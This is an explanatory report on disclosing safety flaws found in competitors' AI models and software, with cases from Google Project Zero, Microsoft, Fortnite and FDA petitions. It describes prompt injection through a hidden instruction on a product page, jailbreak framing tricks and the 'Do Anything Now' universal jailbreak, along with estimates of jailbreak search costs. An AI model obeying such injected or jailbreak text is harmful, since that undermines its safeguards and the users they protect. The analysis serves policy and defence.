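# How AI developers use safety flaws found in competitors' models

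## How flaws in AI models are reported, and what a competitor can gain

AI developers test their own models for flaws before and after release. They also come across flaws in competitors' models, and sometimes look for them deliberately. A developer can buy access to a competitor's model like any other customer and run the same tests it runs on its own. It can then report what it finds to the competitor, a government or the public, or keep the finding to itself. Any of these choices may benefit the developer commercially as well as make people safer. The issue became pressing in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, after learning of a flaw that Amazon researchers had found.

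### Flaws, vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

"Flaw" is the broadest of the terms in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twelve systems for reporting AI problems, applies it to any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if the policy is unwritten. This covers any defect in an AI system that can cause harm, with or without an attacker. For example, a recipe assistant has a flaw if it suggests almond flour to a user who has just mentioned a nut allergy.

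A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit on purpose. Suppose a shopping assistant reads product pages for its user, and a seller hides an instruction to recommend his toaster in white text on a white background. If the assistant follows the instruction, it has a type of vulnerability that security researchers call prompt injection.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful or forbidden answers. For example, an AI homework tutor might refuse to write whole essays, but produce one when a pupil asks to see "what a good pupil might hand in". That jailbreak is narrow if it works only for essays, and universal if the same wording unlocks a whole class of things the tutor should refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a real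 example of a universal jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", a block of text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

Companies sort incoming reports along these lines, and a report may not fit any category. OpenAI runs a security programme for vulnerabilities and a separate *Safety Bug Bounty* that pays outsiders for reporting abuse and safety problems that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Most companies offer less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies with AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies that addressed AI flaws usually accepted reports of prompt injection (71%) but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%). Piao and colleagues describe an unsettled argument that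 partly explains this. One view is that AI vulnerabilities are a new kind of vulnerability, because they exploit rules that a system has inferred from data rather than rules a programmer wrote. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a prompt that leaks private data is as much a vulnerability as a database bug that does the same.

### Why jailbreaks persist

Developers can make jailbreaks rarer and harder to find, but they have not shown that they can eliminate them. No developer can list every request a model should refuse, so developers train the model on examples and usually add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen inputs and outputs. These systems learn from examples an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to block. Better data make the boundary more accurate, but as CNAS explains, no model generalises perfectly from its training data, and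 an attacker can look for the places where the boundary is wrong.

A developer can also make its classifiers block a wider range of requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only harmless material. Ordinary users then meet refusals they find absurd, which limits how large a margin any company will set.

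The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though for some models the search was taking experts longer than before. In January 2026, according to CNAS, more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. A month later AISI developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for every provider at present. The company had an obvious interest in that view, having just lost a product over a jailbreak, but the results from AISI, which sells no models, also support it.

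Some models are harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one by its method would probably cost more than $14,000. That figure is a lower bound for one set of attack tools, and FAR.AI held some attacks back.

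A well-funded team that looks for a jailbreak in a competitor's model can expect to find one, so outsiders learn very little from the fact that it did. They learn more from how much the jailbreak unlocks and whether other models would have failed the same test.

### The finder's four choices

Anyone who finds a flaw in another company's product can tell the developer, report it to a government, publish it, or stay silent. They can also combine these, for instance by telling the developer in March and publishing in June.

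Software security has the longest experience here, much of it gathered by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed flaw reports between finders and companies since 1988. Telling the developer first is the start of what security people call coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives the usual order:

1. Someone discovers the flaw.
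2. The finder reports it to the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator, a third party that checks reports and passes them on.
3. The recipient confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The company develops and tests a fix.
5. The public learns of the flaw and the fix together.
6. Users install the fix.

The embargo is the agreed period of secrecy between the report and publication. In software it has typically lasted a few months, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The last two steps are different for an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can install the fix for everyone at once and publication can wait until it has done so.

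CERT/CC warns that an embargo is more likely to leak as more parties join and time passes, and that if one person can find a flaw, so can another. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on the release of AI models, extends the second point, arguing that as AI drives the cost of searching for flaws towards zero, attackers will find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it. If that is right, secrecy protects less than it used to, and a finder has an honest argument for publishing quickly, though a finder who wants to embarrass a competitor can use the same argument.

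A flaw can be published in part or in full. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* defines limited disclosure as telling users enough to protect themselves while withholding the details an attacker would want. Full disclosure releases all the details, often with working attack code. Its defenders argue that it lets customers press the company for a fix and make informed choices between products. They also argue that it lets other researchers check the claim, which a vaguer notice may not allow.

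Some people who find a flaw tell no one about it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) treats this as often reasonable, because the finder may be busy or the product may be near the end of its life. Some finders stay silent in the hope that nobody malicious will notice the flaw. It is hard to say how often they are right, because these flaws are never disclosed.

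CERT/CC's list sorts choices by how much information they release and does not treat escalation separately. For AI models, who receives the information matters at least as much. A government can warn the operators of power grids or banks, and it can compel action from a developer that ignores a private report. It can also force the product off the market, which neither a coordinator nor the press can do.

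With AI models, the first of the four choices is often harder than it sounds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they have. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but only from researchers who sign confidentiality agreements. Those agreements do not clearly allow the finder to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, although Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 does allow it. A finder who goes straight to a government or the press may have been unable to find a suitable channel, so skipping the developer is a reason to ask questions but does not settle them.

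### When the finder is a competitor

An academic who finds a jailbreak usually wants credit, a fee or a fix. A competing developer may want those too, but it also has a standing reason to look for flaws. A flaw in the other model may lead customers to switch, prompt a regulator to hold back the competing product or write rules the developer already meets, or earn the developer a reputation for being careful. The developer has the skill to find flaws because it employs people who attack its own models all year, and it has access to the other model as a customer and sometimes as a business partner.

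CERT/CC advises companies to "presume benevolence" in people who take the trouble to report a flaw. That is sound advice for the engineers who have to repair the product, because the flaw is just as real whatever the reporter had in mind. It is weaker advice for a government deciding whether to act against a company on that company's competitor's word, or for a customer deciding whether to switch. They are relying on more than the truth of the report. A report can be accurate in every line and still serve mainly to hurt a competitor, and there are several ways to arrange this:

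- The finder picks the moment. It holds a flaw for weeks and releases it in the week of the competitor's launch, or before a large contract is awarded. The innocent version looks similar, since outside testers often get their first access to a model at launch and reports bunch up there anyway.
- The finder picks the recipient. The same two pages cause a quiet repair if they go to the developer's security team, and perhaps a suspension if they go to a ministry.
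- The finder picks the flaws. A company that tests five models and publishes the failures of one has said nothing false. FAR.AI's leaderboard guards against this by running the same attacks on every model and publishing all the results.
- The finder frames the severity. It can announce "a jailbreak" and leave out that the trick unlocks one minor behaviour, or that older and weaker models will do the same thing with no trick at all. Even "universal" is elastic. A technique that works on half the harmful requests in a domain fails FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold, yet it could pass under CNAS's looser wording, "many different requests". A catchy name helps too: CERT/CC observes that giving a vulnerability a brand makes it no more dangerous technically but can force companies to move it up the queue.
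- The finder says nothing about its own model. Many jailbreaks work on several developers' systems at once, and readers who hear of a failure in one product will tend to assume that the company pointing it out has checked its own.

The developer of the flawed model is tempted to play the flaw down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers grade the jailbreaks outsiders send them by unpublished standards, and have reason to grade them as less serious because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. If a competitor also exaggerates the flaw, the two companies can give very different accounts of the same transcript.

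### A worked example

Nobody appears to have measured how much a company gains by exposing a competitor's flaw. The logic of the decision is still easy to show with an example in which every number is invented.

A developer has found a flaw in a competitor's model. Publishing it would bring an immediate gain of 8 in customers and reputation, but the competitor may retaliate by publishing a flaw in the developer's own model, in which case the developer would lose 10. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the expected gain from publishing is 8 − 10*p*, compared with 0 from staying silent. Publishing is therefore the better choice only if *p* is below 0.8. With a 30% chance of retaliation, the developer expects to gain 5, and with a 90% chance it expects to lose 1.

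Because the threshold is high, fear of retaliation deters the finder in this example only when retaliation is close to certain. Testers keep finding jailbreaks in almost every model, so the competitor will rarely lack the means to retaliate, but the finder has to guess whether it would choose to. A developer whose own model is unusually hard to break can assume a lower *p* and publish more freely.

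Publishing also has to beat more than zero if a private report has some value to the finder. For example, if the competitor would return the favour by sharing its own findings, and this is worth 2, publishing has to beat 2, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

If the flaw also affects the finder's own model, attackers and journalists will try it there once it is public. If that exposure lowers the finder's payoff by 5, publishing yields 3 − 10*p*. This is better than saying nothing only when *p* is below 0.3, and better than a private report, worth 2, only when *p* is below 0.1. If the exposure lowers the payoff by 8 or more, publishing is never better than saying nothing, even if *p* is 0. The gain of 8 would probably shrink as well, because customers have little reason to switch to a model with the same flaw.

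The finder can avoid this by repairing its own model before it publishes. It would want to make that repair anyway, so the work involved doesn't affect the comparison. If the repair is complete, the threshold returns to 0.8, but jailbreak repairs seldom are, so some of the finder's own exposure would remain. The competitor's users stay exposed during the delay, which looks to an outsider like a courteous embargo.

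Flaws shared by different developers' models are common enough to matter, and the existing reporting channels handle them badly. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same weakness. For some flaws, it is unclear who should receive the report. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness in every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, but could identify no single company responsible for fixing it.

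In *Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments*, Khouzani, Pham and Cid (2014) model competing firms whose systems run on a common platform. Each firm decides how much to spend on looking for vulnerabilities and then how many of its discoveries to share. They propose a mediator that collects discoveries from every firm and controls what each receives in return, so that no firm loses its competitive edge by sharing. In the model, this makes firms more willing to search and share than when sharing is opportunistic, without any payments between them. The result is theoretical, and real companies would have to trust the mediator.

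None of the sums above include the harm the flaw might do to people. The 8 is the finder's private gain, and it would be the same for a trivial flaw that got good publicity. A serious flaw that also affects the finder's own model might score below zero, and the finder might never disclose it. The most profitable choice for the finder can also benefit the public, but the calculation doesn't ensure that it will.

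### The test for each case

Motives are hard to prove, and companies usually have more than one. The cases that follow are therefore assessed with four questions about conduct, which outsiders can at least sometimes answer from the record. The cases come from ordinary software and medicines as well as AI.

1. Was the report true? Someone other than the finder should be able to reproduce the flaw. A false report fails at once, while a true one has only passed the first question.
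2. Who was told first? If the developer heard before anyone else and had time for a fix, the finder gave up most of the advantage of surprise. If a government or the press heard first, it matters whether the developer had a working channel, whether it had ignored earlier reports, and whether attackers were already using the flaw.
3. Was the same standard applied to the finder's own products? The best evidence is a finder that ran the same test on its own model and published that result too. CNAS proposes that US government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry, which would answer this question without relying on the finder's candour.
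4. Who judged severity? The finder gains from a high rating and the developer from a low one, so a rating from either needs a check by someone with no stake in the result. The checker also needs an agreed scale, and when the government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026 the industry, by Anthropic's account, had none for jailbreaks.

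## Software companies that published flaws in competitors' products

In July 2014 Google created a team called Project Zero to look full-time for flaws in any widely used software. Evans (2014), announcing the team, promised that it would report each flaw only to the software's maker and log it in a database, where the public could read about it later, usually once a fix was out. Google has its own phone system (Android) and web browser (Chrome), so the makers were often its competitors. Of the 376 flaws the team reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, Schoen (2022) counted 96 in Microsoft's products, 85 in Apple's and 60 in Google's own.

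### The 90-day deadline

Project Zero gives a company 90 days to release a fix and then publishes the technical details, even if there is no fix. Its FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019) explains that Google's researchers had spent more than a decade letting each company decide when details could be published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, while attackers regularly found the same flaws themselves. Some AI developers have since adopted the 90-day period.

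A fixed deadline also makes it harder to use a flaw against a competitor. If the date of the report determines the publication date, Google can't time publication to a competitor's launch unless it plans three months ahead. Willis (2020), writing for the team, said it wanted to apply deadlines "without fear or favour" and to give no company, including Google, preferential treatment.

The rules have changed several times:

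| From | Time to fix | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 90 days | On day 90, or earlier if a fix is out and the researcher chooses |
| 2015 | 90 days, plus 14 if the company has scheduled a fix | As before |
| 2020 | As before | On day 90, even if the fix came much sooner |
| 2021 | As before | 30 days after a fix, or at the deadline if there is none |
| 2025 | As before | As in 2021, but the team names the company and product within about a week of its report |

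Flaws that attackers are already using have a seven-day deadline. Willis (2021) expected to cut the standard periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they were still 90 and 30 in 2025.

The early public notice introduced in 2025 is a trial. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers, and that the notice is published so that those phone makers know to ask for it. It contains no technical details. Willis concedes that it may bring "unwelcome noise" to a company that ships its fixes straight to users, since nobody else needs the warning. The notice also puts a competitor's name on a public list before the flaw is fixed, without indicating severity, so a company with ten minor flaws looks worse than one with a single grave flaw.

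Google Project Zero has rarely extended its disclosure deadlines. By its own count, it granted ten extensions in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws, for which the processor makers got 216 days.

### Windows, January 2015

In October 2014 Google privately reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. Microsoft asked Google to wait before publishing it, but Google did so on January 11, 2015, two days before the fix was due in Microsoft's regular monthly update. eWeek's *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure* presents this as the latest of several such disclosures, which may explain why Microsoft responded so sharply.

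That reply, Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), accepted that Google had kept to its announced timetable, but said the decision to publish felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Microsoft said it would be wrong for its own researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date and then publish details that attackers could use. It also said that attackers exploit almost no privately reported flaws before a fix is out, and that they do much more damage with flaws that become public before a fix.

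Microsoft gave no figures, and the two groups are hard to compare. Some flaws become public early because attackers are already using them, so the early group would look worse even if publication did no harm. Google Project Zero claims the opposite, that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. The team argues that most serious attacks need a chain of several flaws, that it usually publishes only one, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a substitute. This is plausible for the flaws Project Zero studies, but the argument comes from the company that publishes them.

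Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) argued that Microsoft had imposed a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when security companies depended on its goodwill, and was now complaining that Google had done the same.

Google's defence is convincing on motive. It told Microsoft first and gave it 90 days, and there is no sign that it chose the date to hurt Microsoft. The defence is weaker on safety, because Google kept to a deadline that Microsoft was about to miss only slightly, which left Windows users exposed to a published flaw for two days. Google had a reason to refuse an extension, since a company that gets one exception will ask for another, but it soon made its policy more flexible without deciding case by case. In February 2015 it added the 14-day grace period, moved deadlines that fell on weekends or US holidays, and extended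 the 90-day policy from Project Zero to the whole company (Google, 2015).

According to Google Project Zero, by July 2025 companies had used the grace period to fix 238 flaws, and the team had published another 60 with no fix available. If companies had worked at the same speed under the original rule, the team would have published all 298 unfixed.

### Windows, October 2016

The next quarrel concerned two flaws that attackers were already using together. On October 21, 2016, Google told Adobe about the one in Flash, a browser add-on, and Microsoft about the one in Windows. Adobe released a fix on October 26. By October 31, Microsoft had released neither a fix nor a warning, and Google published a description of the Windows flaw, including the system call that triggered it, in *Disclosing vulnerabilities to protect users* (2016).

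Google published the flaw three days after its seven-day limit had passed. Microsoft planned to release its fix on November 8, and in *Our commitment to our customers security* (2016) it called Google's decision "disappointing" and said it put customers at greater risk. Yet in a note to its 2015 complaint, Microsoft had said that it might itself warn about a flaw in another company's product before a fix existed in some cases, including when there was evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

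The Windows disclosure gave ordinary users little to act on. They could update Flash, which would break the attack as Microsoft described it, but Google could only advise them to install Microsoft's fix for the Windows flaw once it was released. The details were perhaps more useful to defenders in large organisations, but also to any attacker who had another way into the browser.

During the dispute, both companies published information that was useful to anyone at risk and also marketed their own products. Google mentioned that Chrome on Windows 10 blocked the Windows part of the attack. Microsoft said that users of its Edge browser on the latest version of Windows 10 were safe, recommended that all customers upgrade to Windows 10, and described how its paid security service would detect the intruders.

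Google has sometimes relaxed the seven-day rule. Four of the ten extensions were for flaws under active attack, including a Windows flaw in 2020 that got 23 days. In 2016, Microsoft had ten days to fix a flaw and would have needed 18. The 2020 extension suggests that Google could have waited in 2016 without giving up the rule, although the two attacks may have put different numbers of people at risk.

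### Chrome, October 2017

A year later Microsoft published a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, following the procedure it had urged on Google. Its researchers had built a tool to test the JavaScript engine in Microsoft's own browser, and they ran it on V8, Chrome's engine. SecurityWeek reports that the tool first found an information leak, which the team developed into a way to run its own code inside the part of Chrome that displays web pages. Microsoft told Google about the flaw, Google fixed it in September, and Microsoft published it in October. Google paid a bug bounty of $7,500, according to Sophos' *Microsoft tears into Chrome security as patching feud continues* (2017).

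Microsoft's post covered much more than the flaw. Chrome runs web pages in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that limits what an intruder can reach. MyBroadband's *Microsoft nails Google over Chrome security* (2017) reports that Microsoft's Jordan Rabet questioned whether a strong sandbox was enough to make a browser secure, and criticised Chrome for having few defences against an attacker who gets code running inside it. AskWoody's *Microsoft security's unseemly jab at Google* notes how much of the post was about Edge's superiority.

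O'Callahan (2017), in *Microsoft's Chrome Exploitation And The Limitations Of Control Flow Integrity*, accepted that an intruder can do serious damage without leaving the sandbox. He rejected as "basically wrong" the sales message that a protection in Edge would have stopped similar flaws from doing the same harm there.

Microsoft also complained, with more reason, that Google had put the corrected code in V8's public repository three days before the fix reached Chrome, so an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the correction. Google's own security team, Project Zero, takes much the same view. It says that a public correction to source code is usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers read such corrections. The gap persisted in 2019 to 2021, when, by Schoen's figures, Chrome's engineers took an average of 5.3 days to make a correction public and another 24.6 days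 to release it to users. For Apple's browser engine, the second step took an average of 61.1 days.

Microsoft found the flaw with a tool it also ran on its own product, told Google first and waited for the fix. It still used the flaw in a publicity campaign. Coordinated disclosure protects users while a flaw is being fixed, but it doesn't limit what the finder says afterwards.

### The Fortnite installer, August 2018

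Epic Games released its game Fortnite for Android phones in August 2018 and told players to download it from Epic's website. Morris (2018) reported in *‘Fortnite’ for Android Will Skip the Play Store. Should Google Be Worried?* that a main reason was the 30% fee Google charged in its app store, Google Play. Google stood to lose a great deal of money if other developers followed.

Google's engineers found a serious flaw in the installer. It saved the game in storage that other apps could write to, so a malicious app already on the phone could swap the game for malware. Google also blamed Samsung, whose phones accepted the download after a check that malware could easily pass, according to notes quoted in The Verge's *If there was malware on the device* (2023).

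TechTarget's *Fortnite vulnerability on Android causes disclosure tension* reports that Google told Epic about the flaw on August 15 and that Epic released a fix the next day. Epic then asked Google to keep the details private for the full 90 days so that players had time to update. Google replied on August 24 that the fix had been out for seven days and that it would publish the details "in line with Google's standard disclosure practices". Epic's founder, Tim Sweeney, accused Google of trying "to score cheap PR points". In a statement to Game Informer, reported in *Epic and Google Clash Over Fortnite Android Vulnerability* (2018), he thanked Google for the audit but called the early publication irresponsible.

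Google's rules allowed it to publish when it did, but in this case they left the date to the researcher, who until 2020 could publish at any point after a fix came out. The 2020 version of the rules would have required Google to wait until November 13, and the 2021 version until September 15. Willis did not mention Fortnite when he explained why the 2020 version removed the researcher's discretion, but he did say that some companies had found the team's decisions about when a flaw counted as fixed unpredictable.

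Much more is known about Google's motives here than in the other disputes, because Epic sued Google over its control of Android apps. TechSpot's *Epic avoiding the Play Store prompted Google to create a 'Fortnite task force'* describes a court filing in which Epic cited internal Google documents. According to Epic, a Google task force met daily about Fortnite's move away from Google Play, and Google took the flaw to "friendlies" in the media after nine days to discourage other developers from following. Those are an opponent's claims, but some of the documents became public at the trial in November 2023. *Why Google decided to plant the Fortnite bug story, it seems* (2023) reproduces meeting notes in which someone asks how best to make Samsung "feel a tremendous amount of heat". Hollister, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the Google executive Hiroshi Lockheimer denied any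 plan to tip off the press and that Epic then produced an email of his that suggested otherwise.

Dave Kleidermacher, Google's head of Android security, testified that security teams commonly publish a flaw once a fix exists, so that other researchers can learn from it. That is true, and it would explain why a company lists a flaw in a technical database, but not why it calls a reporter.

Google's private report made players safer, since Epic fixed a dangerous flaw within a day. Google's handling of the publicity afterwards looks mainly competitive. These were separate decisions, and an outsider can infer little about how a company will handle publicity from its good record of reporting flaws privately.

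### How Google treats its own products

Google's claim to treat itself like everyone else is easier to check than most claims about motive, because Project Zero publishes figures by company. Schoen's data cover flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 and that companies had since fixed:

| Company | Fixed flaws | Average days to fix | Fixed after the deadline and grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
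| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 4 |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 4 |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 1 |

Google collected these numbers, which make it look good, but its more recent numbers are less favorable. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows that three flaws in BigWave, a video component of Google's Pixel phones, took about 200 days to fix, while the slowest Windows fixes on the same list took 103 days. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were past their deadline and still open. Five were in Pixel or Android, and Google had known about two of them since March 17. Project Zero's decision to publish this list is evidence that the team was not trying to make Google look good.

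Before publication, only Project Zero's members and a few engineers who work with the team part-time see its reports on other companies' products, so Google's product teams get no head start on repairs.

The deadline does not determine which products the team examines. Of the 44 reports still within their deadline on November 3, 2026, 33 had gone to Apple, whose iPhone is the main alternative to Android phones. This concentration may be innocent, since 30 of the 33 concern code that handles images and could come from a single research project. Schoen says individual researchers largely choose their own targets. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objected that Google is not neutral, because it gains by reducing confidence in competitors' products. Another reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half the flaws then listed under the new policy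 were in Google's own products. Both were right, although Google's share of the list has since fallen. CERT/CC does not have this conflict of interest, because it sells no software.

Google also gains influence over its competitors' engineers. Its Project Zero team acknowledges that some companies have prioritized its reports over those from people who set no deadline. If the flaws in those other reports were more dangerous, this left users less safe.

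### What publication costs, and what it speeds up

Economists have measured how much a flaw costs the company that has it, which is the closest measure of what a competitor might gain. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, compared software companies' share prices around the day a flaw was announced with the prices predicted from general market movements. On average, a company lost about 0.6% of its market value, or $0.86 billion. It lost more if the flaw was severe, if its market was competitive, or if no fix was ready. A finder who wanted to do damage would therefore publish before a fix was ready, a practice Microsoft objected to in 2015. The loss is only a rough guide to a competitor's gain, because investors may be reacting to repair costs as well as the possible loss of customers.

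*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and colleagues, found that once a flaw was public, the chance that the software's maker would release a fix at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. This supports Google's central argument with data Google did not collect, but it does not show whether the benefit of faster fixes outweighed the harm from attacks that publication made possible. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), by Arora and a partly different group, found that companies released fixes for shared flaws sooner when more of their competitors were affected. They were also quicker when the flaw affected companies in other markets, so competition for customers cannot be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that the first company to release a fix reveals the flaw in everyone else's product.

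In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose present a mathematical model of two competing companies that decide how much to spend on security, how much security information to share, and what to charge. Sharing and spending reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the companies are large or their products are close substitutes. Close competitors benefit because better security raises demand for both products and reduces price competition between them. The model covers companies that share information about their own security problems, but not a company that finds a flaw in its competitor's product and can use it to take customers.

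Investors can profit from a flaw without selling a competing product. In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet against St. Jude Medical's shares, published flaws in the company's heart devices without telling it first. The security company MedSec had found the flaws and brought them to Muddy Waters in exchange for a share of the profits. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day. The following January the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the home transmitter for the devices had vulnerabilities, and St. Jude released a fix. In March 2018 the Israeli company CTS Labs gave the chip maker AMD less than a day's notice before announcing flaws in its processors, and said it might have a financial interest in the result. Viceroy Research, a short seller, declared AMD's shares worthless the same day. AMD, whose share price had hardly moved, confirmed the flaws about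 a week later but pointed out that an attacker would already need administrator access to the machine.

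## Drug companies that used safety petitions to delay competitors

In the disputes over Windows, Chrome and Fortnite, the company that found the flaw told the product's maker and then the public. Drug companies in the United States can also go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before it goes on sale. Anyone, including a competitor, can file a written "citizen petition" asking the FDA to take some action or refrain from one. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* dates the process to the 1970s and says it was meant to give ordinary citizens a way to raise concerns. But Chen, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety*, examined 1,915 petitions from 2001 to 2013 and found that manufacturers had filed most of them against other manufacturers. Individuals and non-profit organisations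 filed 18%.

### How a petition delays a competitor

A brand-name medicine usually starts with a temporary monopoly, under a patent or a period of exclusivity set by law. Once that ends, other companies can sell generics, which are cheaper versions with the same active ingredient. The maker of a generic can rely on the original safety trials, but it has to show that its version is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount of the ingredient at the same rate. Brand-name companies have mostly used petitions to attack that evidence. The process works like this:

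1. A generic company applies to the FDA for approval.
2. The brand-name company files a petition asking the FDA to refuse unless the generic passes further tests.
3. The FDA has to consider the petition on its merits and answer it, which can take specialists from several fields.
4. The FDA may hold back its approval of the generic in the meantime, since it doesn't want to approve a drug with a safety question open.
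5. The brand-name company goes on selling at a monopoly price until the FDA has dealt with the petition.

A petition can therefore be profitable even if the FDA rejects all of it. A brand-name drug loses 45% to 90% of its market share in the first year after a generic arrives, according to figures collected in *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016). *Citizen Petitions: An Empirical Study* (Carrier and Wander, 2012) estimated that one petition delayed a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL by 133 days and cost consumers $600 million, or about $4.5 million a day.

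### How often the petitions were right

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, co-wrote both studies. The first covered several kinds of petitions, while the second covered only 505(q) petitions, which ask the FDA to act against a pending generic and are named for the section of the law that governs them. The FDA publishes its own count of 505(q) petitions, most recently in the *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, which runs to September 2023.

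| Source | Petitions | Share from brand-name companies | Denied | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier and Wander | 258 filed in 2001–2010 | 68% | 81% | 19% |
| Carrier and Minniti | 124 filed in 2011–2015 (505(q) only) | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| FDA | 265 resolved in fiscal 2008–2023 (505(q) only) | Not given | 71% | 4%, plus 22% in part |

The two denial rates for 505(q) petitions differ largely because Carrier and Minniti read 23 decisions that granted petitions only in part and counted 17 of them as denials in substance. For example, Allergan wanted the FDA to require more tests from companies copying its eye medicine Restasis. The FDA refused, but "granted" a request to disclose which tests it would accept. Counting that decision as a denial seems fair.

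A low success rate doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can sincerely believe a weak argument. Carrier and Minniti therefore looked for other signs of delay. The average petition grew from 14 pages in 2011 to 32 in 2015, and the FDA granted only one of the 31 longer-than-average petitions it decided. For 50 of the 129 brand-name products involved, a petition arrived within six months of a patent or exclusivity period expiring, and the FDA denied 49 of those 50. Bayer filed one the day before a patent on its contraceptive Mirena expired.

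The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because generic companies tend to seek approval around these expiry dates, so honest objections would cluster then too. Carrier and Minniti also found that the FDA approved six generics on the same day that it denied a petition against them, which suggests that the petition was holding up the approval. But they also suggest that the FDA may wait to deny a petition until the generic is ready, so that the brand-name company can't challenge the denial in court first. In that case, the petition may not have delayed the approval.

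Repeated petitions are harder to explain as sincere safety concerns. Between 2008 and 2015, Teva filed eight petitions against generic versions of Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug, which brought in about $3 billion a year. Two were more than 130 pages long, and none succeeded. The FDA rejected the last one after 15 days and approved a generic from Sandoz the same day.

Some petitions from companies with a commercial interest were justified. In 2011, two drug companies asked the FDA to limit potentially DNA-damaging impurities in oxycodone painkillers, and the FDA agreed to require limits. The only late petition the FDA granted also concerned impurities, in generic versions of the addiction treatment Suboxone. A rule against petitions from competitors, or against petitions filed at a time that suited the petitioner, would have excluded valid concerns as well as delaying tactics.

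### Shire ViroPharma and Vancocin

The most extreme known case concerns Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, described it in *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2018). ViroPharma bought the drug in 2004. By 2011 it had nearly quadrupled the price, and annual revenue from the drug had risen to almost $300 million, from about $40 million in 2003. No patent or exclusivity period protected the capsules, but competitors stayed away because the FDA expected them to run expensive trials in sick patients to prove that a generic was equivalent.

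In February 2006 the FDA told generic companies that cheaper laboratory tests would be enough. ViroPharma filed its first petition against the change the next month. Over six years it made 46 filings: 24 petitions and additions to petitions, 18 public comments, an application for three more years of exclusivity, and three lawsuits against the FDA. According to the FTC, no company had ever made so many filings to the FDA about a single drug. The FTC also alleged that ViroPharma never submitted any clinical data, even though its own consultants had said it had no chance of persuading the FDA without them.

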